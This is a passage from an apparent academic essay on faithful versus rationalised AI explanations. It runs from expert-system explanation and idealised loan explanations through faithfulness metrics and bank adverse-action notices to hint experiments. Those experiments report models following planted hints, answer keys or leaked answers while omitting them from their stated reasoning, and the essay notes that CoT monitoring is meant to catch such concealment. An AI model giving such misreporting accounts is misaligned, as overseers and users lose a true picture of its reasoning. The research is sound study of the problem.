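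Swartout and Moore's approach produces a short, relevant explanation suited to its reader by choosing which parts of the system's own knowledge to present, without adding an argument from outside the system. Wick and Thompson had treated the gap between what a system does and what a user can follow as a reason to build a second line of argument. Swartout and Moore's approach weakens that case because it closes some of the gap without one.

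Drawing on the same knowledge isn't enough to make an explanation faithful, though. RIETO shares a knowledge base with the lathe planner and can cite only rules available to it, but the planner may not have used them. To find out what a system did in a particular case, an explainer also needs a record of it, and Moore and Paris include such a record among the sources an explanation should use.

Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues write in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that developers were slow to adopt the Explainable Expert System because it made them describe their subject more abstractly than problem-solving required. This extra work improved only the explanations. Barzilay and colleagues also criticise REX because its explainer has to repeat much of the reasoning the expert system already did.

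In *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, Fennel and Johannes suggest a way to preserve the reasons with less effort. Developers would write rules in the form "if, then, because" and collect the "because" in their first interviews with an expert, when experts tend to do more explaining than problem solving. Fennel and Johannes say an explanation needn't reflect the whole reasoning process, but it should at least give the user a feeling for how the problem is structured and how the system searched for an answer.

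The Explainable Expert System depended on people writing down the knowledge used to build the program. Nobody does this for a language model, which learns its methods in training. Claude has no stored record of why it adds numbers along two paths, so its developers can't make its reasoning readable in Swartout's way and have to discover it first.

### A good argument for a faulty rule's result

Kühn and Birk ask whether a reconstructed explanation deceives the user. They raise the objection that a convincing argument is of little use if the system may not have used it here and may not use it next time. They accept this objection from developers, who need a trace to verify that the system works correctly. But they think an end user mainly wants to know how good the proposed solution is.

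To defend this, Kühn and Birk distinguish three solutions to a problem: the one that would work best in practice, the one the system proposes, and the one the explainer's arguments support most strongly. The system misleads its user if its proposal is far from the best solution, and the explainer misleads her if its arguments support a solution far from the best. It matters less whether the system and the explainer agree. Kühn and Birk also expect the explainer's assessments to be more accurate than the system's. The system has to settle every detail of a plan and may ignore relevant knowledge in order to finish at all, whereas the explainer can apply all of that knowledge to one detail.

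Suppose a fault makes the planner choose a size 15 insert for every job. Size 15 happens to be right for today's job, so RIETO justifies it with the textbook rule, and the user learns nothing about the fault. Tomorrow's job needs size 12. If she asks about the insert again, RIETO should find that the applicable rules all recommend size 12 and report that it can't justify the plan, which may reveal the fault.

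That is a better defence than a mere justification would give, but it has limits. She has to ask about the insert, which is one of many details in a plan that she could ask about. The defence also works only if the fault lies in the planner and not in the knowledge base. If somebody copied the wrong size from the textbook, the planner will use the faulty rule and RIETO will cite it as a reason. RIETO's check, which Kühn and Birk call independent, is independent only of the planner. REX's separate knowledge gives it an advantage here, although its designers have to collect the knowledge twice.

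RIETO's answers to "why" also favour the plan, as Kühn and Birk acknowledge. If some rules support size 15 and others oppose it, a user who asks why the plan uses size 15 sees a rule that supports it, and she has to ask a different question to see the opposing rules. Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam answers suggests showing both sides every time would be safer.

Some end users, like maintainers, need traces. Southwick holds that a user must understand a conclusion well enough to take responsibility for acting on it, and he judges an explanation by whether it equips her to act on the conclusion or refute it. He warns that some explanations make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. A machine operator who has never maintained a computer program still needs the trace if she relies on the planner and runs its plans every day, because she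 will want to know whether it always chooses size 15.

If RIETO's window included a note that its arguments were not the planner's, the operator would at least know that she couldn't learn from them how the planner chooses its inserts.

### Idealised explanations

Barzilay and colleagues' program, the Security Assistant, advises software engineers on protecting computer systems. When it works out that a security measure prevents some kind of damage, it keeps track of the measure, where it is installed, the damage, where the measure prevents that damage, and any other damage that would disable the measure, but its explanation uses a simpler relation between the measure and the damage. In one case, the program explains that certain measures prevent illegal logins, which could otherwise lead to illegal access and then to someone modifying or replacing a data file.

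This describes the program's own reasoning, with some detail left out, rather than giving the reader a new argument. A reader might still come away falsely believing that the measure works whatever else goes wrong. An explanation is an idealisation if it deliberately includes or encourages a falsehood like this but is right about what matters for its purpose.

Scientists routinely use idealisations. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another, though neither is true of any real gas. The law still correctly predicts that the pressure in a sealed container will rise as the gas gets hotter, and the false assumptions help people understand why by showing that the size of the molecules makes little difference.

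Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), uses this comparison to defend programs such as LIME. Critics call LIME's simple models rationalisations, but Fleisher replies that many scientific models also misrepresent what they describe and still provide genuine understanding of it. On his view, a false model can do this if it captures a real pattern in the system's behaviour that is relevant to what its audience wants to understand.

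A made-up loan shows how this differs from reconstruction. A lender's model weighs forty facts about each applicant, but the outcome depends mainly on debt. The model refuses people whose debts exceed a certain share of their income, and the other facts move that limit around between 38% and 42%. Priya owes 55% of her income, and the model refuses her. She has also been in her job for only 14 months, and the lender's written policy requires two years, though the model takes no account of this. The lender could give her either of two explanations:

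| | Idealised | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| What the lender tells Priya | The model refuses people whose debts exceed 40% of their income | Our policy requires two years in the same job, and you have had yours for 14 months |
| Is it true? | Not exactly, since the limit varies | Yes |
| Does it describe what the model did? | Yes, approximately | No |
| What happens if she acts on it? | She reduces her debts to 30% and the model accepts her | She waits ten months with the same debts and the model refuses her again |

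An explanation can't be judged faithful or unfaithful just by counting its errors. The reconstructed explanation contains no false statement about Priya or the policy, but it doesn't help her understand the model. The idealised one is strictly false but gives her the information she needs. Researchers have tried to define more precisely when a simple description matches a complicated computation, for example by using causal abstraction.

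An idealisation is only right about what matters for some purpose, and the person who chooses the purpose of an explanation may not be its reader. Suppose the lender's limit is 42% in rich districts and 38% in poor ones. The sentence about 40% is as accurate as before, never more than two percentage points out, and it still serves Priya well. But it hides the difference between districts, which is what a regulator would most want to know about the model. It also misleads an applicant from a poor district who owes 39% of his income, because it implies that he should have got the loan.

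Emily Sullivan takes up this problem in *SIDEs* (2024), short for "separating idealisation from deceptive explanations". She agrees with Fleisher that falsehood isn't a problem in itself, and she rejects Rudin's inference that people should avoid explanations of opaque models because those explanations must be wrong somewhere. But she thinks researchers have to show that a particular distortion serves a legitimate purpose, and can't assume it does because distortions work in physics. She finds that the leading methods for ranking a model's inputs by importance are liable to fail as idealisations, as are those that tell people what change would have altered a decision, and she suggests remedies for both.

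This seems the right way to limit Fleisher's defence. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, such as at very high pressures, and switch to a better equation when it does. Someone who gets an explanation from LIME usually does not know how different another applicant would have to be before the simple model stopped matching the complex one. Priya's lender could fix this by adding a sentence that tells applicants the limit varies by a couple of points and why.

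A simple explanation also doesn't mean that the case was simple. *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think* reports experiments in which methods produced simple explanations even for examples that people found complex to label. An applicant who owes 40% of his income could get the same one-sentence explanation as Priya, although his result depended on the other 39 facts.

### Summaries of a model's reasoning

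Some AI companies show users a summary of a model's chain of thought instead of the text itself. OpenAI did this when it introduced o1 in September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, it said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It wanted to read the raw text for signs of misbehaviour, such as attempts to manipulate the user. It argued that this would work only if it didn't train the model to make the text acceptable to users. It didn't want to show users the text without that training.

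Anthropic introduced summaries with its Claude 4 models in May 2025. It said that a smaller model condensed long chains of thought, which was needed only about 5% of the time because most were short enough to display in full. Neither company's announcement included a measurement of how closely the summaries matched the original text.

A summary of a model's reasoning may be an idealisation or a reconstruction. If a model tries three approaches to a problem, abandons two and succeeds with the third, a summary that describes only the third is an idealisation. It describes the successful method correctly but wrongly suggests that the model went straight to it. If the summariser finds the third approach hard to follow and writes a neater argument for the same answer, the summary is a reconstruction. A user who sees only the summary can't tell which kind it is.

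A summariser can also change the meaning by leaving something out. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer to get 0.8 as a cosine. If a model did the same and its chain of thought showed this, a summariser might drop that part as a digression and report that the model "evaluated the cosine and multiplied by 5". The summary would be shorter and clearer, but it would falsely imply that the model had calculated the cosine, the only step that should have worried the user.

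In the real case, the chain of thought contained no such admission, so even a perfect summary would have misled people. A summary can't be more faithful to the model's computation than the chain of thought is, unless the summariser corrects an error by luck. Checking a summary therefore requires comparing it with the chain of thought, and comparing the chain of thought with the computation. The first comparison is much easier because a company has both texts. It could have people read a sample and publish how often the summaries omit a hint, a doubt or a change of method that affected the answer.

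Users might not lose much if they get a good summary, since even the full text didn't help participants in Palod and colleagues' study reject wrong answers. Most people who want a recipe or a holiday plan probably have no use for thousands of words of false starts.

The arrangement resembles the one Kühn and Birk recommended, with the detailed record for developers and something more readable for everyone else. It has the same weakness, since many people outside the company rely on a model repeatedly. A hospital that wants to know why a model keeps recommending the wrong dose needs to look for a fault, as a developer would, but may have only the summaries.

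OpenAI mentions competitive advantage as a reason to withhold the full text, presumably because rival companies could use it to train their own models. That is understandable, but an idealisation is supposed to leave out what the reader doesn't need. If a company also leaves things out to protect itself, the reader can't assume that whatever is missing was unimportant to her.

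## What has to match for an explanation to count as faithful

Every explanation leaves things out, including a company's summary of a model's reasoning. A language model performs billions of multiplications to produce a single word, and nobody could read a list of them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations as inherently simplified and potentially imprecise approximations. People who demand faithfulness therefore can't ask for a perfect match, and have to say which aspects of the derivation an explanation must match and how closely.

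### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". An explanation contains less information than the process it describes, so it will deviate from that process for some inputs. A researcher who looks for such an input will usually find one, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it unproductive to keep declaring methods unfaithful on that basis.

Many tests of faithfulness also rest on doubtful assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Claude and a pocket calculator both get 95 for 36 + 59, but by different methods. A test that relied on this assumption would penalize an explanation method for describing them differently, even though accurate explanations of the two should differ. Another assumption is that each part of an input contributes independently, which is false whenever one fact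 matters only in combination with another. Jacovi and Goldberg collected these assumptions from the literature and left judging their merit to later work.

They would prefer to judge faithfulness on a scale. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others. They left the details of the scale to other researchers too.

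Any such scale requires deciding what counts. Suppose one explanation of a lender's model covers debts, income and savings, and predicts 95% of the model's decisions. Another covers debts and postal district, and predicts 90%. The first scores higher, but a regulator who suspects the lender of penalising people for where they live would learn more from the second.

### A simpler model of the same process

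Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the computation. Such an abstraction is a simpler model whose parts correspond to parts of the computation, and whose result still matches the computation's when someone makes corresponding changes to both.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues that shows how researchers can check this. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The check has four steps:

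1. Propose a simple model, in which the city determines the state and the state determines the capital.
2. Say which features inside Claude stand for the state.
3. Change Texas to California in the simple model, which then gives Sacramento.
4. Make the corresponding swap inside Claude and see whether it answers Sacramento too.

It did, so the explanation passed a test it could have failed. The simple model doesn't cover how Claude handles grammar or spelling, which it doesn't need to explain.

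*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the correspondence between the simple model and the network as part of what researchers are evaluating. This makes sense because, as the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out, almost anything can count as running almost any program if people may match up states however they like. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result by Sutter and colleagues that revives this worry for causal abstraction, even though many people assumed that requiring causes to match, and not only states, would prevent the problem. A claimed match therefore means little unless the correspondence is simple or researchers fix it before they look at the results.

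Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four criteria. They apply them to a model that writes out how to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

- Causal relevance: every step makes a difference. If someone could replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step doesn't belong in the explanation.
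- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the reasoning given. It doesn't if the prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model simply copies the 32.
- Completeness: the explanation discloses every critical cause, which would include the hint.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

Soundness differs from the other three criteria because an accurate report can fail it. If the model miscalculates the third side as 16 cm and gets a perimeter of 33 cm, an accurate report of this is unsound. Barez and colleagues say they sometimes want models whose reasoning is sound enough for people to learn from. That is a good reason to want a better model, but not to call an accurate report of a bad one unfaithful. It seems best to drop soundness and keep the other three.

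Relevance also has a problem, because models often have several routes to the same answer. A model might remember that 12 × 12 is 144 and also calculate the square root of 144. If it does both, blocking only one route still leaves it with 12, so by the negation test neither step is relevant, although the model used both. A researcher would have to block both routes at once to see that they mattered.

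### What readers take an explanation to describe

In a later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and add the reader's understanding to it. They begin with networks that a program assembles from named blocks for each question. A diagram of the blocks describes the computation precisely, but other researchers called such diagrams unfaithful when a block did something other than its name suggested. For example, if a block called "find dogs" responds to anything brown, a reader will misunderstand the diagram even though it correctly shows which blocks ran.

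Jacovi and Goldberg propose aligned faithfulness. The explanation must accurately describe what caused the decision, and the decision process must work the way readers will assume from the explanation.

They illustrate the need for this with what they call a Trojan explanation. In the two-stage review classifier, the first stage could reach a verdict itself and encode it in the position of the highlighted words, near the beginning for a good review and near the end for a bad one. The second stage could then use the position and ignore the words. The highlighting would be faithful in the usual sense, because the second stage received nothing else, but no user would guess how the classifier worked.

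To see whether this could happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict a classifier's decisions from the positions of the highlighted words alone. For one classifier of film reviews, the network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This shows that the positions carried information about the decisions but, as Jacovi and Goldberg say, it doesn't prove that the second stage used that information.

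Šekrst and Geld find a similar gap in natural language autoencoders, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2026. One copy of a model turns an internal state into a few English phrases, and another copy turns the phrases back into numbers. Training rewards the phrases if the numbers are close to the original state. For several Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation between states. But phrases can identify a state without describing it correctly, as the nickname "Tiny" can pick out a very large man.

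Besides checking reconstruction, the developers tested whether editing the phrases changed what the model wrote. When Claude was about to finish a couplet, the phrases mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The developers changed this to "mouse", converted both versions back into numbers and used the difference to adjust the model. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the state affects the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld are more doubtful when the phrases say that a model believes it is being tested. A state that merely registered an artificial-sounding prompt would produce the same results in the developers' checks. In their view, what a sentence claims has to be true, and it isn't enough that another program can extract the right information from it.

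It is often unclear what highlighted words are meant to show. Jacovi and Goldberg list eight things that a reader might take highlighting to mean and group the plausible ones into two kinds. The words might be a summary that the model made before deciding and then relied on, or evidence that it picked out afterwards. In one of their examples, a long and mixed review of a plastic book holder has only the word "nice" highlighted. That is reasonable as evidence for a positive verdict, but if it is a summary, the model decided without using the reviewer's complaint about the price.

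Readers also differ, so an explanation could be aligned for an engineer but not for a customer. It would be unreasonable to call an explanation unfaithful just because one person misread it. But people who publish explanations can usually predict the common misreadings, and a label such as "evidence selected after the decision" would prevent many of them.

### Two measures and a flu diagnosis

Researchers who want to quantify faithfulness usually compare an explanation with the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. This criterion is easy to test, but an explanation can meet it without describing the model's reasoning, as Rudin pointed out about COMPAS.

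Other measures change the input and watch the model's score. Let s(x) be the score that the model gives its own answer for the input x, such as the probability of that answer. Let R be the set of features that an explanation picks out as important. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of tests for highlighted explanations, uses two measures:

- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone). This is how much the score falls if the model sees only the chosen features. Lower is better.
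- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). This is how much the score falls if the model sees everything else. Higher is better.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a patient has flu. Its input states that she has a high temperature and chills, and that her housemate has flu.

| What the model knows | Probability of flu |
|---|---|
| Temperature, chills and housemate | 0.9 |
| Temperature only | 0.5 |
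| Housemate only | 0.3 |
| Chills and housemate | 0.7 |
| Temperature and chills | 0.5 |

One explanation names her temperature and another names her housemate. Temperature is the better explanation on sufficiency, because keeping only the temperature loses 0.4 and keeping only the housemate loses 0.6. The housemate is better on comprehensiveness, because removing that fact loses 0.4 and removing the temperature loses 0.2. Temperature is the most informative fact by itself, but the chills can partly substitute for it, while no other fact can substitute for the housemate.

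Both results are correct. A doctor who wants the best single piece of evidence for flu should hear about the temperature. If the doctor has time to double-check only one fact, it should be the one about the housemate, because the estimate would fall furthest if that fact were wrong.

A third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every feature a number, φ. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines it by making many changes I to the input and averaging the squared error in the predicted effect:

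Infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ·I is the drop in score that the explanation predicts, and the part in square brackets is the actual drop. A lower value of the whole expression is better.

The best explanation depends on which changes the researcher makes. If the researcher removes either the temperature or the housemate, the best explanation gives temperature 0.2 and the housemate 0.4. If the researcher instead removes everything except the temperature or everything except the housemate, the numbers for chills and housemate should add up to 0.4 and those for temperature and chills to 0.6, so temperature must get 0.2 more than the housemate. If the researcher uses all four changes equally, the best explanation gives temperature and housemate 0.3 each and chills 0.2. The same measure can therefore rank either fact higher or rank them equally. *On the (In)fidelity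 and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity, each for its own choice of changes.

### The choices inside every measure

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. In the paper's example, adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the measures can disagree even when the model isn't erratic.

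They then rewrite eight measures in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(ω)], for comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ is a rule for assessing each comparison, and A is a rule for aggregating the assessments into one number. Four of the eight measures look like this:

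| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in favour of the explanation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the chosen features | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | Everything except the chosen features | The score falls | One comparison |
| Infidelity | The input with a range of changes | The explanation's numbers predict each change in the score | Average |
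| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of features replaced | The score falls more when the replaced features have larger numbers | Correlation |

An earlier survey, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), also found that definitions of faithfulness vary in how researchers change the input and how they score the effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of changes and a stated margin of error, and requires that the model's training covered inputs with those changes. The training requirement is sensible, because the flu model's estimate of 0.7 for chills and housemate may be weak evidence of how it normally reasons if it was never trained on records without a temperature.

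Shanklin and colleagues think three kinds of consideration can justify a choice: explanatory ones, about the explanation's form and what it explains; institutional ones, about rules on what it must disclose; and normative ones, about the purposes of disclosure. They try this out on a real procedure.

### A bank's reasons for refusing credit

When a US creditor refuses credit, it must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to choose these reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the method. It has four steps:

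1. Group related facts into factors, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose an approved reference applicant, real or imaginary.
3. Divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors. As with the taxi fare that Alice and Bob shared, each factor's share is its average effect over every order in which the factors could switch from the reference's values to the applicant's.
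4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The score is the logarithm of the odds that the applicant will default, so a higher score is worse. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the last step of the bank's procedure ranks notices of the same length exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would. The procedure therefore evaluates faithfulness, although it looks like just a sharing rule.

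The choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose each percentage point of income that Mei owes adds 0.1 to her score, and each year of credit history subtracts 0.1. She owes 50% and has two years of history. An applicant who only just qualifies owes 40% and has three years, so debt accounts for 1.0 of the difference in their scores and history for 0.1. An excellent applicant owes 35% and has 20 years, so debt accounts for 1.5 of the difference and history for 1.8. If the notice has room for only one reason, that reason will be her debt in the first comparison and her short history in the second.

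Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting favours a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one of its purposes is to teach her where she fell short. One example in the official guidance also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. These are good arguments, but the guidance gives them only limited support, because its other example uses the average of all applicants. Nair and colleagues' method allows a reference near the threshold, but their illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each measure.

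How an explanation should treat factors that work together remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short history and high utilisation (using up most of the available credit) add 4 to the score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Share under the bank's method | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
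|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Whichever of the interacting factors switches last adds the whole 4, so each gets 2 on average. A notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries, even though correcting utilisation alone would help the applicant more than correcting either of the other two alone. If the utilisation figure is a mistake, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

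Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but not in another. Suppose the 4 applies if the history is short or the utilisation is high, and she has both problems. Correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would count under this rule, just as neither route to the square root of 144 counted under the negation test. The bank's method would still give each problem 2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that dividing up joint effects has some merit, but that the bank would have to explain why this should determine which factors an applicant is told about.

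The grouping in the first step also needs a justification. If the bank had combined history and utilisation into one factor, that factor would have had a share of 4 and ranked first. But a larger group is less informative. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group of facts about revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. It also notes that shares can sum exactly to the difference between two applicants without showing that the bank chose the right reference. Shanklin and colleagues leave the assessment and aggregation rules for future work, so they have found support for only one of the choices they identify.

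### Whether faithfulness is too indefinite to require

Disagreements like these have made some researchers sceptical. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Azzolin and colleagues questioned whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for networks that process graphs. A sceptic could go further and argue that if two respectable measures produce opposite results for the same explanation, a rule that explanations must be faithful seems to set no particular requirement.

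Shanklin and colleagues reply that faithfulness is one relation that people haven't fully specified. They consider three reasons why measures might disagree. People might have rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. They might be measuring the same quantity with different errors, like two thermometers. Or they might share a general requirement but fill in the details differently. Shanklin and colleagues think the third reason applies to the eight measures, since each tests whether a claim about the model's behaviour is correct, but the claim differs between measures. An explanation has to make a definite claim before its accuracy can be tested, and highlighting a word doesn't make one.

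Faithfulness is a clear enough standard to demand of explanations, just as accuracy is for maps, even though a map of an underground railway is accurate about the order of the stations and inaccurate about the distances between them. In the flu model, "her temperature is the best single piece of evidence" and "the estimate depends most on her housemate" are both true. The measures seemed to conflict only because it was unclear which kind of claim each explanation was. Some explanations fail all three measures however people fill in the details, such as a lender's letter that cites a missed payment that never happened.

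This answers the sceptic's general argument but not the complaint about reliability. If deleting a word produces an input unlike anything in the model's training data, the measurement may be wrong even when everyone agrees on what to measure.

The reply also works better for highlighted words and numerical scores than for the sentences a language model writes about itself. Shanklin and colleagues consider only measures that compare a model's scores for different inputs. Two programs could always give the same scores even if one adds by carrying and the other uses Claude's two parallel paths. Every measure in their framework would treat the programs identically, but "I carried the 1" would be true of only one of them. For Barez and colleagues, faithfulness is about that difference. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that people who disagree over which facts about a model matter would be disagreeing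 about the concept itself, and they limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanation they studied.

Sentences are easier to test in one respect, though. "I carried the 1" makes a definite claim, so people don't have to choose an interpretation first.

Part of the dispute about faithful explanations is about what an explanation means. Suppose a lender tells an applicant, "Your debts are above our limit." The lender might mean that this fact led its model to refuse him, that he would have been accepted with lower debts, or only that it was entitled to refuse him. Checking the first claim requires examining the model's computation, the second requires testing the model on a changed application, and the third requires reading the lender's policy. People may agree about all the facts and still disagree about whether the explanation is faithful or a rationalisation, because they interpret it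 differently.

Making the claim explicit would end that disagreement but not the whole dispute. A lender can make almost any letter accurate by claiming less in it. The applicant can still object that he needed to know what the model did and got only a true statement about the lender's policy.

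## How often AI systems' explanations follow their reasoning

A lender can truthfully tell an applicant what its model did only if someone can find out. The simplest method would be to ask the model, which works if its explanations usually follow its reasoning. Nobody can yet trace all of a large language model's reasoning to check this, so researchers use indirect tests. They plant a hint and see whether the model mentions it, alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, trace parts of the computation, or measure how well an explanation predicts the model's other answers. The share of explanations that pass ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the test, the model and the task.

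### Hints that models leave out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that began with sample multiple-choice questions. In one version, they reordered the options so that every sample had the same correct letter, such as B. The models then often chose B for the new question. They never mentioned the pattern, and they wrote detailed arguments for B even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that biases like this reduced accuracy by as much as 36%.

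Both models are out of date, but later researchers kept the basic design. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, tested six kinds of hint on models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. It has four steps:

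1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to that option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Have another model judge whether the chain of thought shows that the answer depended on the hint.

The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times, and their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was largely unrelated to model size.

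DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed since the earlier study. The choice of judge does affect the results. The rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9% when Young used a different procedure, which searched for key words first and used other models only for unclear cases. A figure like 39% or 75% therefore describes a model under one version of the test, not its general level of honesty.

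Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, used similar hints but asked for the explanation after the model had answered. Their general question was "What were the reasons behind your choice?" The table compares how often GPT-4o acknowledged the hint when answering that question with how often Young's models acknowledged it in their chains of thought.

| What the hint claimed | 12 reasoning models, in their chains of thought | GPT-4o, asked afterwards |
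|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | Not tested |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 54% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 0% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 14% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 26% |

GPT-4o is an older model and each of its figures is based on only 50 cases, so the comparison is rough. But the low figures in the last column suggest that a model can use an answer key and then, when asked for its reasons, talk only about the question.

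Alon and colleagues also varied who gave the hint. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, followed a hint, it acknowledged the hint 21.2% of the time if it came from a Stanford professor, but only 2.3% of the time if it came from a taxi driver. Readers would presumably trust an answer less if they knew it came from a taxi driver, so leaving out the hint makes the explanation more convincing.

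Where the explanation appears also matters. Young searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. Another possible explanation is that he had told them to select exactly one answer, and some may have written little else. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint, even if the developer could find it in the chain of thought.

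### Whether hint tests exaggerate the problem

Barez and colleagues mention Zaman and Srivastava's caution that tests like these can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still a dangerous risk. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist develops the objection further in a 2024 essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. People also leave things out when they explain their decisions, sometimes because they aren't aware of them and sometimes because a full list would be too long, and this isn't usually taken to mean that human explanations are worthless.

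An explanation can reasonably leave out minor influences, but hint tests count only cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, so an explanation that omits the hint has usually omitted what changed the answer. The rest of the explanation may still be true. Suppose a student can't decide between B and C, hears that a professor favours C, looks at C again, and finds an argument that convinces her. Another student hears the same thing, writes down C, and makes up an argument to go with it. If neither mentions the professor, both fail the test, even though the first student's account of her reasoning is only incomplete, while the second's is a rationalisation.

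Hint tests can't easily separate these two cases, so they don't show how often models invent reasons. They are also weak evidence about ordinary use, where most questions don't come with a planted wrong answer.

Another difficulty is that some newer models no longer follow the hints. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore them reliably, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5, saying that it had no viable replacement. If a model never follows hints, the test can't measure whether its explanations mention hints that affected its answers. Ignoring hints is some progress, but it doesn't show that the model would mention a subtler influence. Other models do still follow hints. In Young's study, hints changed 20% to 45% of answers on average, depending on the model.

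### Altering and deleting steps

Another way to test a chain of thought is to alter it. If the model's answer stays the same however the text is changed, the answer can't have depended much on the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues took chains written by Claude models, cut them short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes, and had the model answer from the altered text. How much the answers depended on the chains varied widely between tasks. Larger models also depended on their chains less, and the researchers suggested this was because they could often predict the answer without a chain.

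The essay by nostalgebraist compares being the model in this experiment to losing control of your own voice. Someone asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris. A machine makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets you choose the last word. If you say "French", the experimenter marks you as unfaithful because you ignored the reasoning you were made to say. To pass, you would have to say "Italian", which you know is wrong.

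The analogy shows that inserting a mistake can penalise a model for getting the answer right. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, avoid this by deleting sentences instead. They took away one sentence at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also showed the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it still reached the same answer, which they call sufficiency. Their overall score is:

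Score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

A high score means that the model needs each sentence and that no sentence is enough alone. On school maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 87.5% and a sufficiency of 1.7%, which gives a score of 0.86. Other models gave very different results:

| Model | Answers changed by deleting a sentence: film reviews | Answers changed by deleting a sentence: school maths |
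|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 10.9% |
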